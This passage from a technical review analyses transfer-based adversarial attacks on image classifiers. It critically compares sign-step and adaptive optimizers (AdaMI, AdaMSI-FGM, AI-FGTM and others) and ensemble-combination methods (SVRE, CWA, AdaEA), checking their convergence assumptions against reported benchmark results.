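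The plots also show the loss along random directions, which is not what the attacks optimize. In a space of 268,203 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the loss can look flat in such a plot and still fall steeply in the direction that RAP's inner loop would find.

Ge and colleagues came closer to a causal test by running I-FGSM and MI-FGSM with and without the gradient penalty. The penalty clearly helped, raising average success on seven unseen models by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. But it also brought in information from a random neighbour, which improves transfer by itself, and the team didn't report how much flatter the resulting examples were. The results therefore don't fully support their claim to have validated the flatness hypothesis.

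The positions of the samples make the flatness explanation harder to accept. RAP takes its gradients at points where the loss is lower than at the current image, and half of PGN's points lie downhill from random neighbours. According to the max-min argument, these low points are the ones to raise. Yet GGS moves its samples uphill and transfers better than both. It may still end on a flat maximum, as its plots suggest, but then the search for low points doesn't explain why these attacks work.

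Older evidence concerns the surrogate rather than the attack. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025), Wu and colleagues found in 2018 that local roughness in a model's loss surface harms the transfer of examples made on it. This fits with the benefit of averaging, which smooths out such roughness. However, an attack can smooth its path without ending on a flat maximum.

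A cleaner experiment would compare adversarial examples of the same image that have equal surrogate loss and perturbation size but differ in measured flatness. If the flatter ones fooled more victim models, that would directly support the hypothesis. If they didn't, the gains of RAP, PGN and their successors would have to come from the directions their sampled gradients provide.

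## Should each step use the sign of the gradient?

Nearly all the attacks described so far find a direction in different ways, then keep only its sign at each pixel and move every pixel by the same amount. A smaller group keeps some information about the size of the gradient, which adds little or no computation. Two of these attacks, AdaMSI-FGM and AdaMI, have convergence proofs, which sign-based attacks lack. However, most of the gains in transfer are small, and the proofs assume a kind of loss surface that neural networks don't have.

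The textbook alternative to the sign step is the projected gradient method, which adds the gradient itself:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + αₜ · ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)).

Despite its name, PGD differs from the projected gradient method because it takes the sign of the gradient before each step. The difference matters when an attack has a fixed budget for each pixel and only ten steps. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the gradient was (+0.02, −0.005). Suppose the gradient never changes and the step size moves the first pixel by 1.6 per step. After ten steps, the projected gradient method has moved the first pixel by 16 and the second by only 4. Sign steps move both by 16, which raises a linear loss by 0.40 instead of 0.34. The gradient's overall size also changes during an attack, so without the sign, a step size that suits the first step may be ten times too large for the last.

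### The sign step as a choice of step size

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, showed that the two methods are more closely related than they look. If a pixel's gradient at step t is dₜ, and it isn't zero, then

sign(dₜ) = dₜ / |dₜ| = dₜ / √(dₜ²).

PGD is therefore the projected gradient method with a separate step size, α/|dₜ|, for each pixel. This step size depends only on the current gradient, so PGD does not track whether a gradient of 0.02 is large or small for a given pixel.

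AdaGrad, an optimizer from machine learning, replaces the current square with the average of all squares so far:

dₜ / √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₜ²) / t).

Suppose a pixel has gradients of 0.2, −0.2 and 0.02 in its first three steps. At the third step, the average square is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.0004)/3 = 0.0268, and its square root is 0.164. Dividing the third gradient by this root gives 0.02/0.164, or about 0.12. The table gives each move in units of α. The last column includes a further division by √t, which is part of the paper's algorithm.

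| Step | Gradient | Sign step | AdaGrad scaling | AdaGrad scaling, divided by √t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −1 | −1 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

At the third step, the pixel's gradient is a tenth the size of the earlier ones. A sign step still moves the pixel by the full amount, while AdaGrad hardly moves it. A pixel whose gradients are always small still makes full-sized moves under AdaGrad, because the method scales each gradient by that pixel's own past gradients, not by those of other pixels.

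Dividing by √t limits each pixel's movement to α per step, because a gradient can be at most √t times the root mean square of the pixel's gradients so far. A pixel with a constant gradient moves by α, then 0.71α, then 0.58α, and after ten steps it has moved 5.0α, half as far as with sign steps. The printed algorithm therefore leaves part of the budget unused for the pixels with the most consistent gradients. This loss is smaller when gradients grow, because each new gradient is then large compared with the average.

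Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023) published an earlier form of the identity in *Adapting Step-size*. They also proposed two attacks, AdaI-FGM and AdaMI-FGM, that use accumulated squares instead of the sign. They reported that AdaI-FGM consistently beat I-FGSM, but claimed only that AdaMI-FGM "remains competitive" with MI-FGSM.

### Why sign steps can miss the maximum

Near the top of a smooth peak, gradient steps shrink along with the gradient, but sign steps of a fixed size don't, so they jump back and forth across the top. Reducing the step size over time fixes this.

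It doesn't cure a second problem, which is that taking signs can change the direction so much that the attack never approaches the maximum. Take a loss that depends on the changes a and b to two pixels:

J(a, b) = −|a − b| − ½|a + b|.

Its highest value is 0, at a = b = 0. Suppose the attack starts at (2, 0), where the gradient is (−1.5, +0.5). The sign step lowers a and raises b by the same amount, so a + b stays at 2. With steps of 0.3, the pair reaches (1.1, 0.9) after three steps and (0.8, 1.2) after four. The gradient there is (+0.5, −1.5), so the next step returns to (1.1, 0.9), and the attack alternates between those two points forever. Smaller steps bring the attack closer to (1, 1), where the loss is −1, but not to (0, 0).

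The true gradient lowers a three times as fast as it raises b, so the sum falls at every step. AdaGrad at first makes the same moves as the sign step, apart from their size, because each pixel's past gradients are all alike. Once the pair has crossed the ridge a few times, each pixel's past gradients include about as many of size 1.5 as of size 0.5. This history makes the larger gradient produce the larger move, so the sum starts to fall and AdaGrad can converge.

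### What the convergence theorems assume

Long, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, combined AdaGrad's scaling with momentum. Written as an ascent on the loss, their attack, AdaMSI-FGM, takes the step

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + αₜ · ∇J(xₜ)/√vₜ + βₜ · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)).

The division works pixel by pixel, and vₜ holds each pixel's average squared gradient. The last term repeats a share βₜ of the previous move. Most attacks fix this share in advance, but AdaMSI-FGM computes it from the sizes of the last two gradients:

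βₜ = sₜ₋₁ / (sₜ + 1), with sₜ = λ^(t/2) · ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁ and λ between 0 and 1.

The theorem shows that the regret, the total amount by which the loss falls short of its maximum over all T steps, grows no faster than √T. The average shortfall per step therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The proof assumes bounded gradients, a loss J that is concave in the image, and a step size that shrinks over time. It doesn't assume a smooth loss, an assumption that Long and colleagues consider far from realistic for deep networks.

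AdaMI is the 2025 attack by Tao and colleagues. It keeps MI-FGSM's accumulator gₜ₊₁ and replaces the sign with a division by the accumulator's own history:

vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √vₜ₊₁).

β is a constant between 0 and 1, and setting β = 0 gives back the sign of the accumulator. By the theorem, the shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/√T even in the worst case. This again requires a concave loss and bounded gradients, along with a step size of α/√t and a momentum factor that decays as μ · λᵗ⁻¹.

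A concave function's value at the midpoint between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. Every local maximum of such a function is also a global one, so the attack can't get stuck at a low peak. Tao and colleagues argue that a successful attack has raised the loss, so one can suppose that the loss is locally concave, and that the box is small enough to extend this assumption to the whole box. But a rise in the loss doesn't imply local concavity, because an increasing function can have any curvature.

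For a network such as ResNet-34, which they used as their main surrogate, the assumption that the loss is locally concave is wrong almost everywhere. Within each of the network's many regions, the label scores are linear functions of the image, and the cross-entropy loss of linear scores is convex, not concave. With two labels, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the true label's lead over the other. The loss is 0.007 at m = 5 and 5.007 at m = −5, so the average of the two is 2.5, which is greater than the loss of 0.69 at the midpoint, m = 0. The same inequality holds on a smaller scale inside every region where the loss has a nonzero gradient. The loss can still bend downwards where regions meet, so it may look roughly concave on a larger scale, but this isn't guaranteed. The many separate peaks that Mądry and colleagues found inside the box are also hard to reconcile with a concave loss,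 whose highest points must form a single connected plateau.

Bounded gradients are a reasonable assumption for a trained network on a bounded set of images. The remaining conditions fit the experiments less well:

- AdaMSI-FGM's theorem needs a shrinking step size, but the experiments used a constant one.
- AdaMI's theorem covers the average of all the images that the attack passes through, whereas the attacker submits the last one.
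- The experiments set AdaMI's λ to 0.999, so the momentum factor has lost less than 1% by the tenth step and is practically constant.

The choice of λ also makes the guarantee uninformative at ten steps. The paper first proves its bound for a simpler version without the division by √v. Two terms in that bound, with the same constant in front, are proportional to 1/√T and μ/((1 − λ)² · T). At λ = 0.999, μ = 1 and T = 10, the second term is about 316,000 times as large as the first, and the two become equal only at 10¹² steps. Long and colleagues warn that λ shouldn't be too close to 1 for this reason, and they used 0.6.

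The theorems show that adaptive scaling fixes a defect of sign steps on concave problems, such as the two-pixel example above. They don't show that AdaMI or AdaMSI-FGM finds the maximum of a neural network's loss, and neither theorem involves a victim model.

### AdaMI against MI-FGSM

Tao and colleagues tested these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-34 as the surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 8/255, which is half the usual budget. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column is the average over seven victim models, calculated from the individual results. APGD adjusts one step size for the whole image as the attack progresses. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks, including versions of APGD, and needs no tuning.

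| Attack | ResNet-34 (surrogate) | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | Seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.7 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 13.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 20.6 | 24.9 | 13.9 |
| APGD | 99.6 | 20.8 | 22.2 | 13.2 |
| AutoAttack | 99.6 | 20.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| AdaGrad | 99.8 | 21.4 | 28.4 | 14.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 36.8 | 47.2 | 27.0 |
| AdaMI | 100.0 | 38.4 | 51.5 | 28.9 |

AdaGrad gains an average of one point over I-FGSM, although the paper calls this improvement remarkable. AdaMI gains 1.6 points over MI-FGSM on Inception-v3 and 4.3 on DenseNet-121. The two DenseNet-121 figures, 47.2 and 51.5, also appear under VGG-16 in another of the paper's tables, so one of the labels is probably wrong. Momentum, by comparison, adds 13 points to I-FGSM's average.

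AdaMI's gain over MI-FGSM depends on the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, AdaMI beat MI-FGSM by 2 to 5 points on all seven victim models in a second set of tests. With Swin-T, a vision transformer, it did better on three victims and worse on four.

The choice of divisor also matters. The variant AdaMI-G divides the accumulator by the history of the raw gradients, as AdaGrad and Adam do. Its average was 27.0%, the same as MI-FGSM's. In AdaMI-G, the numerator grows as gradients accumulate but the denominator does not, so pixels with consistent gradients change by larger and larger amounts. AdaMI divides the accumulator by the history of its own values, which keeps the changes closer to those of the sign step.

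Part of AdaMI's advantage may come from taking larger steps. As printed, the algorithm starts with v₀ = 0, so after the first update v is (1 − β) times the squared accumulator, and every pixel's first step is 1/√(1 − β) times the nominal size (3.2 times if β = 0.9). The team chose β by a grid search that took transferability into account, while the baselines kept their standard settings. AdaMI's images also differed more from the originals than MI-FGSM's did on the paper's own quality measure. A comparison at equal perturbation size would show how much of the two-point gain remains.

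Other attacks can also divide their accumulated gradient instead of taking its sign. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, this change raised the success rates of variance tuning and PGN, which penalizes the gradient norm, by less than a percentage point on each victim model. It added 1 to 3.4 points to NCS, which samples conditionally around many neighbours. On a Chinese traffic-sign database, AdaMI raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 23.9% to 32.3% on VGG-16, but only from 8.2% to 9.5% on ResNet-101. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is marginal in some cases.

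Regardless of these margins, AdaMI lets the attacker stop at any point because its step size depends only on the steps already taken. MI-FGSM sets its step size to ε/T, so the attacker must choose the number of steps, T, in advance and start again to try a different number. With very few steps, though, MI-FGSM may do better because its steps are larger.

### Adam with and without the sign

The Adam optimizer combines momentum with AdaGrad-style scaling by dividing a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Taking the sign afterwards would undo the scaling, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore drops the sign from its attack, AI-FGM. The attack gives each step a fixed Euclidean length, chosen so that the total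 length of all the steps is the same as with sign steps, and then clips the result to the ε-box.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, AI-FGM fooled Inception-v4 60.7% of the time, compared with 54.3% for MI-FGSM. It beat MI-FGSM in all 24 pairings of four surrogates with six victims, by 1 to 6 points. Its gains are more consistent than AdaMI's, but it also uses decreasing steps, and at the paper's settings the first step is three times as long as the last.

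In *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, Zou, Duan and colleagues (2020) introduced AI-FGTM, a different attack based on the Adam optimizer. They objected that taking the sign discards information and turns very small gradients into full-sized steps, which enlarges the perturbation for little benefit. They replaced the sign with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which stays close to its input for small values and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. For example, tanh(0.1) is 0.0997 and tanh(3) is 0.995. Pixels with a strong, consistent gradient still change by almost the full step, while pixels with a weak gradient change by proportionally less.

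The ablation added one change at a time to an attack that already used momentum and transformed images. The figures are averages over four surrogate models and six defended victim models.

| Version | Success rate (%) | Average change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and momentum | 82.0 | 10.46 |
| tanh instead of sign | 82.4 | 9.14 |
| Adam instead of momentum | 83.6 | 9.20 |
| Both | 83.1 | 7.86 |

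Together, the two changes reduce the average change per pixel by a quarter and leave the success rate about the same. Larger perturbations usually transfer better, so this is evidence that moving pixels with weak gradients by the full step contributes little. This supports the objection to the sign, at least for an attacker who wants a fainter perturbation, but an attacker who only has to stay within ε gains almost nothing from the changes.

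Yin and colleagues made AI-FGM's steps shrink during the attack to avoid oscillation around a maximum. Zou and colleagues made AI-FGTM's steps grow, reasoning that the budget constraint makes an attack different from training, so the usual step-size decay needn't apply. Both groups reported better transfer than with constant steps, which is a reason not to put much weight on either argument.

Tao and colleagues also mention an attack built on AdaBelief, a variant of Adam. AdaBelief divides the update by how far each gradient departs from its running average, instead of by the gradient's size. It therefore makes large changes to a pixel whose gradients are large but steady, where Adam would shrink those changes.

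### Weights, logarithms and overflow

The staircase sign method keeps the sign but multiplies each pixel's move by a weight. It sorts the gradient's absolute values into intervals and gives higher intervals larger weights. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* that the sign is a poor estimate of the gradient, and they tested their update by its cosine similarity to the victim model's gradient. Taking signs unavoidably loses some similarity, and if a gradient's values follow a bell curve, the cosine between the gradient and its signs is 0.80.

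But a higher cosine isn't necessarily better when the limit applies to each pixel. Cosine measures the gain in loss for a given Euclidean length, which the ε-box doesn't directly restrict. For a linear loss, the best perturbation in the box is ε times the sign of the gradient, even though a step along the gradient itself has a higher cosine.

SMI-FGRM uses the logarithm of the gradient's size to set how far each pixel moves. It rescales the logarithms to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the image, then applies a function that maps them to values between 0 and 1. A pixel with an average logarithm gets half the maximum move, one two standard deviations above average gets 88%, and one two below gets 12%. This stops the strongest gradients from dominating while leaving the weakest some influence. SMI-FGRM also averages these rescaled gradients over a chain of randomly shifted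 images, which makes it a neighbourhood-averaging attack.

The patch-wise attack, PI-FGSM, which shares its name with the look-ahead variant described earlier, keeps the sign but takes larger steps. With an amplification factor of 2.5 and the usual budget of 16, each step is 4 instead of 1.6, so a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 20. Clipping would normally discard the extra 4, but PI-FGSM passes it to the surrounding pixels. Each of these moves a little further in the direction of the overflow around it, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together.

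The table gives these attacks' success rates in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column averages the rates over the 12 victims, five of which are defences, and excludes the surrogate.

| Attack | Size of each pixel's move | VGG-16 | ViT | 12 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | equal | 36.5 | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| I-FGS²M | staircase weights | 45.6 | 9.5 | 25.7 |
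| MI-FGSM | equal | 57.9 | 14.5 | 33.1 |
| AI-FGTM | tanh of Adam's ratio | 52.9 | 13.2 | 31.0 |
| AdaMSI-FGM | AdaGrad scaling | 64.6 | 15.1 | 34.9 |
| PI-FGSM (patch-wise) | equal, plus overflow | 74.9 | 16.3 | 40.2 |
| SMI-FGRM | logarithmic | 75.1 | 25.9 | 50.1 |

I-FGSM and its staircase version, I-FGS²M, differ only in the weights, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the sign in this table. The weights add 4 points on average and 9 on VGG-16 without computing extra gradients, which shows that the sign discards useful information. Among the attacks with momentum, the advantage is much smaller or absent. AdaMSI-FGM is less than 2 points ahead of MI-FGSM, and AI-FGTM is 2 points behind. An accumulator already partly accounts for gradient size, since one large gradient can outweigh several small ones before the attack takes the sign.

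SMI-FGRM's lead probably comes mostly from its sampling. VMI-FGSM, which averages over neighbouring points and then takes an ordinary sign step, reaches 48.8% on the same 12 victim models.

PI-FGSM has no momentum in the usual sense, yet it outperforms every attack in the table except SMI-FGRM. Its advantage is largest on defences. Against DiffPure, which cleans the image before classifying it, PI-FGSM succeeds 38.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM. A change shared by a whole patch is probably harder to remove than independent changes to single pixels. However, PI-FGSM does worse than MI-FGSM on three of the four vision transformers. Larger steps may account for some of its gain over I-FGSM. VA-I-FGSM, which also takes larger steps, lets the image leave the box during the attack and averages 26.7%, although it also uses gradients for other labels. PI-FGSM's results are still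 hard to explain if equal-sized moves are the main obstacle to transfer.

### Does better convergence mean better transfer?

Some results fit the 2026 review's claim that optimizers that converge faster also transfer better. In Tao and colleagues' plots, AdaMI raised the surrogate's loss faster during the attack than MI-FGSM did, and AdaMI also transfers slightly better. Long and colleagues found that I-FGSM's loss stopped improving while AdaMSI-FGM's continued to a better value. In their tests of eight surrogates at a budget of 4/255, AdaMSI-FGM beat PGD by 4 to 16 points on every victim.

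<br>

The second comparison can't isolate the effect of convergence, because AdaMSI-FGM has momentum and PGD and I-FGSM do not. Momentum may even account for most of AdaMSI-FGM's movement. The experiments used a step size of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 255, so without momentum, ten steps would change a pixel with a constant gradient by only 1, a quarter of the budget. With λ = 0.6 and large gradients of steady size, βₜ is almost 1.3, so each step would include almost 1.3 times the previous one.

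Compared with MI-FGSM, which has momentum, AdaMSI-FGM did better in six of the 12 pairings with ordinary victims and worse in five. It did better in all 12 pairings with adversarially trained victims, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. On the surrogates themselves, it was slightly less successful in all four cases, for example 96.5% compared with 99.3% on ResNet-101. If AdaMSI-FGM transferred better because it optimized the surrogate's loss better, it should have been at least as successful there.

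APGD and AutoAttack are a more direct test because they are meant to attack the surrogate more reliably than PGD does. In the AdaMI paper, they averaged 13.2% and 12.8% on seven victims, compared with 13.0% for PGD and 13.9% for I-FGSM. Long and colleagues found that AutoAttack transferred worse than PGD in 39 of 56 pairings and better in only 13. Neither paper reports how high a loss APGD and AutoAttack reached, and an attack can fool the surrogate reliably without raising its loss very far. These results are therefore clearer evidence against a link between transfer and success on the surrogate than against a link between transfer and convergence in the strict sense.

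The comparison between FGSM and I-FGSM supports the same conclusion. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters* (2023) describes I-FGSM as the stronger optimizer, although its examples transfer worse. AdaGrad is guaranteed to converge on concave problems and MI-FGSM has no such guarantee, yet AdaGrad averages 14.8% on the seven victim models in the AdaMI paper, compared with 27.0% for MI-FGSM.

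The correlation in the review could still hold among attacks that use momentum. AdaMI and AI-FGM are modest evidence for it, and AI-FGTM is evidence against it. Testing it would require the surrogate's final loss for every attack in the benchmark, measured after the same number of gradient computations and at the same perturbation size. For the surrogate, the review reports only success rates, and most are too close to 100% to rank the attacks. Tao and colleagues describe AdaMI as particularly suitable for white-box attacks and write that transfer also depends on factors such as the loss function and the characteristics of the perturbation.

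## How should one update combine the gradients of several surrogate models?

An attacker who has several surrogates can make one example that raises the loss on all of them. Such examples transfer much better than those made on a single model. In the 2018 tests by Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM examples made on one ordinary network fooled Inception-v4 at most 62.1% of the time, while those made on three networks fooled it 81.2% of the time. Each step requires one gradient evaluation per surrogate. Several later attacks replace the plain average with more elaborate methods and report large gains, but most of those gains disappear when the attacks are tested on the same benchmark.

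### Averaging in logits, predictions or loss

A classifier first computes a score for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into the probabilities used in the loss. An attack on K surrogates can average at any of these stages:

- loss: J = (1/K) · Σₖ Jₖ(x, y)
- predictions: J = −log((1/K) · Σₖ pₖ(y | x))
- logits: J = −log softmax((1/K) · Σₖ lₖ(x)) at the true label y.

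The three give different gradients because they weight the models differently. Suppose there are only two labels. Model A still gives the true label a probability of 0.99, and the attack has already reduced it to 0.10 on model B. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the directions that shrink each model's lead for the true label, with these weights:

| Average over | Weight on model A | Weight on model B |
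|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.005 | 0.450 |
| Predictions | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| Logits | 0.116 | 0.116 |

Averaging the losses gives the model that is already fooled 90 times as much weight as the one that is still confidently right, because the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes for the latter. Averaging the predictions reduces the ratio to 9. Averaging the logits gives both models the same weight, though a model whose logits change more with the image still has more influence.

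Dong and colleagues compared the three methods by attacking three networks together and testing on a fourth. The table shows each method's success rate, in percent, averaged over the four choices of test network.

| Attack | Logits | Predictions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.1 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| I-FGSM | 57.8 | 50.8 | 49.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 78.8 | 75.4 | 72.6 |

Combining logits worked best for every attack and every victim model. The team attributes this to logits carrying finer detail about each model's output. The unequal weights are at least as plausible a reason. I-FGSM's success rate on the surrogates themselves was also lower with losses (95.5%) than with logits (99.7%), as it would be if the attack gave too little weight to a surrogate that still classified the input correctly.

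With three surrogates, I-FGSM also transferred better than FGSM to all four victims, whereas FGSM usually transfers better with one surrogate. This fits the explanation that adversarial examples overfit to the surrogate and that extra surrogates act like extra training data. Adversarially trained victims remained harder to fool. Even with six surrogates, two of them adversarially trained, MI-FGSM fooled the held-out defended model only 23% to 40% of the time.

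### SVRE: an inner loop over single models

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) objected in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* that averaging gradients ignores how much the surrogates disagree. On a sample image, the signs of different networks' gradients had very low cosine similarity. Their attack, SVRE, adapts SVRG, the training method that also inspired variance tuning on one model, by using surrogates in place of training examples.

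At each step, SVRE computes the ensemble's gradient ḡ at the current image xₜ. It then runs an inner loop on a copy of the image, z, which starts at xₜ. Each inner step picks one surrogate k at random and computes

g̃ = ∇Jₖ(z) − ∇Jₖ(xₜ) + ḡ,

which is the ensemble's gradient plus the change in one model's gradient since the loop began. For example, suppose that at xₜ a pixel's gradient is 0.9 on model A and −0.5 on model B, so the average is 0.2. If the loop picks A when its gradient has changed to 0.8, the corrected gradient is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.1. If it picks B at −0.55, the result is 0.15. The two models disagree about the pixel's direction, but their corrected gradients nearly agree.

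Each inner step adds its gradient to a running sum and moves the copy by a sign step. After the loop, SVRE discards the copy, adds the loop's sum to its main accumulator and takes one ordinary step from xₜ. With four surrogates, it uses 16 inner steps that each need two gradients, so an outer step takes 36 gradient evaluations instead of 4.

Replacing logit averaging with SVRE raised MI-FGSM's average success rate from 84.1% to 93.6% against a held-out, normally trained network, and from 44.0% to 54.2% against three adversarially trained networks. The gain over I-FGSM was larger, at 16 points, but part of it comes from momentum, because SVRE accumulates gradients in its inner loop even when combined with I-FGSM.

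The analogy with SVRG is weak here too, because plain averaging uses every surrogate at every step and so has none of the sampling noise that SVRG removes in training. The differences between the surrogates and the victim are what limit transfer, and the correction doesn't measure them.

The inner loop brings in gradients from points further away. Sixteen steps of 1.6 can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, much like the trial steps of GI-FGSM. Xiong and colleagues showed that extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because ordinary MI-FGSM on the ensemble got worse as they raised its total to 360 gradients. But MI-FGSM also gets worse with more steps on a single surrogate. A better control would be to run the same inner loop with the averaged gradient at every point, which would show whether picking single models and correcting their gradients matters.

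### CWA: flat peaks that the models share

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, asked what kind of point has a high loss on every model. Near a peak of a model's loss, the drop from the peak is roughly half the curvature times the squared distance. If curvature and squared distance are uncorrelated across models, the average drop is at most half the average curvature times the average squared distance. The team calls a point where both averages are small a common weakness, and their common weakness attack (CWA) looks for one. Seeking low curvature applies the flatness argument to several models.

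Each step of CWA begins with a small move that lowers the ensemble's loss, a one-step version of RAP's reverse perturbation. From there, the attack moves a copy of the image along each surrogate's normalized gradient in turn. It then adds the copy's total displacement from the current image to the accumulator, whose sign determines the actual step. This takes two gradients per surrogate, compared with one for plain averaging.

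Visiting models in turn can align their gradients, for a reason that a second-order expansion makes clear. After a small step βg₁ along the first model's gradient, the second model's gradient is approximately g₂ + βH₂g₁, where H₂ is its Hessian. Averaged over both orders of visiting, the extra term is

(β/2) · (H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = (β/2) · ∇(g₁ · g₂).

The displacement therefore raises both losses and also moves towards places where the two gradients agree. With normalized gradients, it raises their cosine similarity.

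This argument assumes small steps, but the printed settings produce large ones. With β = 50 and pixels from 0 to 1, the first inner step on a 224-by-224 image has a root-mean-square size of 33 on the 0 to 255 scale, twice the perturbation budget. Clipping must therefore determine much of the path, so the expansion explains little of how the method behaves.

The theorem behind the alignment term also fails where the gradients agree. It bounds the average squared distance to the models' peaks by a negative constant times the sum of the products gᵢ · gⱼ, so the bound there is negative, which a squared distance cannot be. The bound makes sense where the surrogates' gradients cancel out, at a maximum of their average loss, but an attack spends most of its steps elsewhere.

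CWA nevertheless raised success rates substantially in tests using four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models, one of them a transformer, as surrogates. Against HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it, success rose from 76.2% for MI-FGSM on the averaged logits to 95.6% with CWA. Gains were also large on adversarially trained victims. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains to CWA making use of the one or two surrogates that resemble the victim, which the four ResNets outweigh under averaging.

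### AdaEA: adaptive weights and a filter for conflicts

*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaEA, which keeps the averaged update but gives more weight to surrogates whose gradients already transfer within the ensemble. At every step, the attack makes a trial image from each surrogate's gradient and measures the loss it causes on each of the other surrogates. It divides each loss by the loss that the tested model's own gradient would have caused. It then averages these ratios for each surrogate, multiplies the averages by 10, and applies a softmax to get the weights. This enlarges modest differences between surrogates. For example, average ratios of 0.5 and 0.4 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

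AdaEA also filters out conflicting gradients. At each pixel, it compares the surrogates' gradients across the three colour channels and averages their cosine similarities. Where the average is −0.3 or lower, it sets the gradient to zero.

The team chose that threshold in tests with two surrogates, and it is much less strict with four. Four directions can't all oppose one another, so their average cosine can't fall below −1/3. If the gradients were unrelated, the filter would remove 35% of positions with two surrogates but only about 3.5% with four. Yet in the paper's ablation with four surrogates, the filter alone raised average success from 27.3% to 42.4%. That gain is hard to explain if the filter removes so few positions, so the code may apply it differently than the paper describes.

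The main tests used two convolutional networks and two vision transformers as surrogates, with I-FGSM as the base attack and a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, AdaEA averaged 45.1% on eight victims, compared with 26.6% for plain averaging. On ImageNet, the figures were 49.4% and 46.4%. The ImageNet gain averaged 5 points on the four transformer victims and 1 point on the convolutional networks.

In the same tests, SVRE scored 0.01 points above averaging on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with MI-FGSM as the base attack, it scored 14 points below averaging. But Chen, Yin and colleagues describe using four inner steps, whereas SVRE's standard setting is four per surrogate, or 16 for the four surrogates here.

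### The 2026 benchmark

In February 2026 Wang and colleagues compared these attacks using four convolutional surrogates: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. Their averages cover 13 models, including the four surrogates, which most of the attacks fool nearly every time. The last column covers only the other nine models, which are four transformers and five defences. SMER uses reinforcement learning to set the ensemble's weights, and MBA samples its surrogates from a distribution over a network's weights.

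| Attack | All 13 models (%) | 9 models without the surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| SVRE | 66.2 | 51.4 |
| AdaEA | 67.1 | 52.6 |
| CWA | 59.7 | 43.2 |
| SMER | 65.3 | 51.7 |
| MBA | 74.1 | 63.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weights are suboptimal and that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform plain averaging. In their table, however, only AdaEA does. It leads by 0.3 points, or 0.4 when the surrogates are excluded from the average, and nearly all of that lead comes from two defences. A lead this small on 1,000 images does not establish an advantage. Using several surrogates matters far more than the rule for combining them, since MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone averages only 27.7% on the same nine models.

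Different test conditions explain some of the gap between the benchmark and the original results. SVRE's largest gains were on convolutional victims similar to its surrogates, and the benchmark has no ordinary convolutional network left to use as a victim. On the three defences tested in both, SVRE's original gains with MI-FGSM were only 1 to 3 points. In the benchmark, SVRE lost 4.4 points on HGD, gained 1.4 on NRP (which purifies the image with a neural network), and made almost no difference on randomized smoothing (which adds noise to the image before classifying it).

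AdaEA probably needs a mix of surrogate architectures to produce large gains. Its weights and filter have more to correct when the gradients of convolutional networks and transformers disagree. In the AdaEA paper's own CIFAR-10 tests, the gain with three convolutional surrogates was 6 points on convolutional victims and 3 on transformers. With two surrogates of each kind, the gain was 11 points on convolutional victims and 27 on transformers.

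CWA's original surrogates included a transformer and two adversarially trained models, so many of the victims resembled a surrogate. The benchmark has no such surrogates. This explains why CWA might gain nothing over averaging, but not why it falls 9 points below it. On HGD it drops from 63.0% to 42.7%, whereas the original tests showed a gain of 19 points. It also fools ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, only 87.1% of the time, which is strange for an attack designed to find weaknesses that all the surrogates share. CWA's several step sizes may need tuning for each set of models.

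### Sampling surrogates from one network

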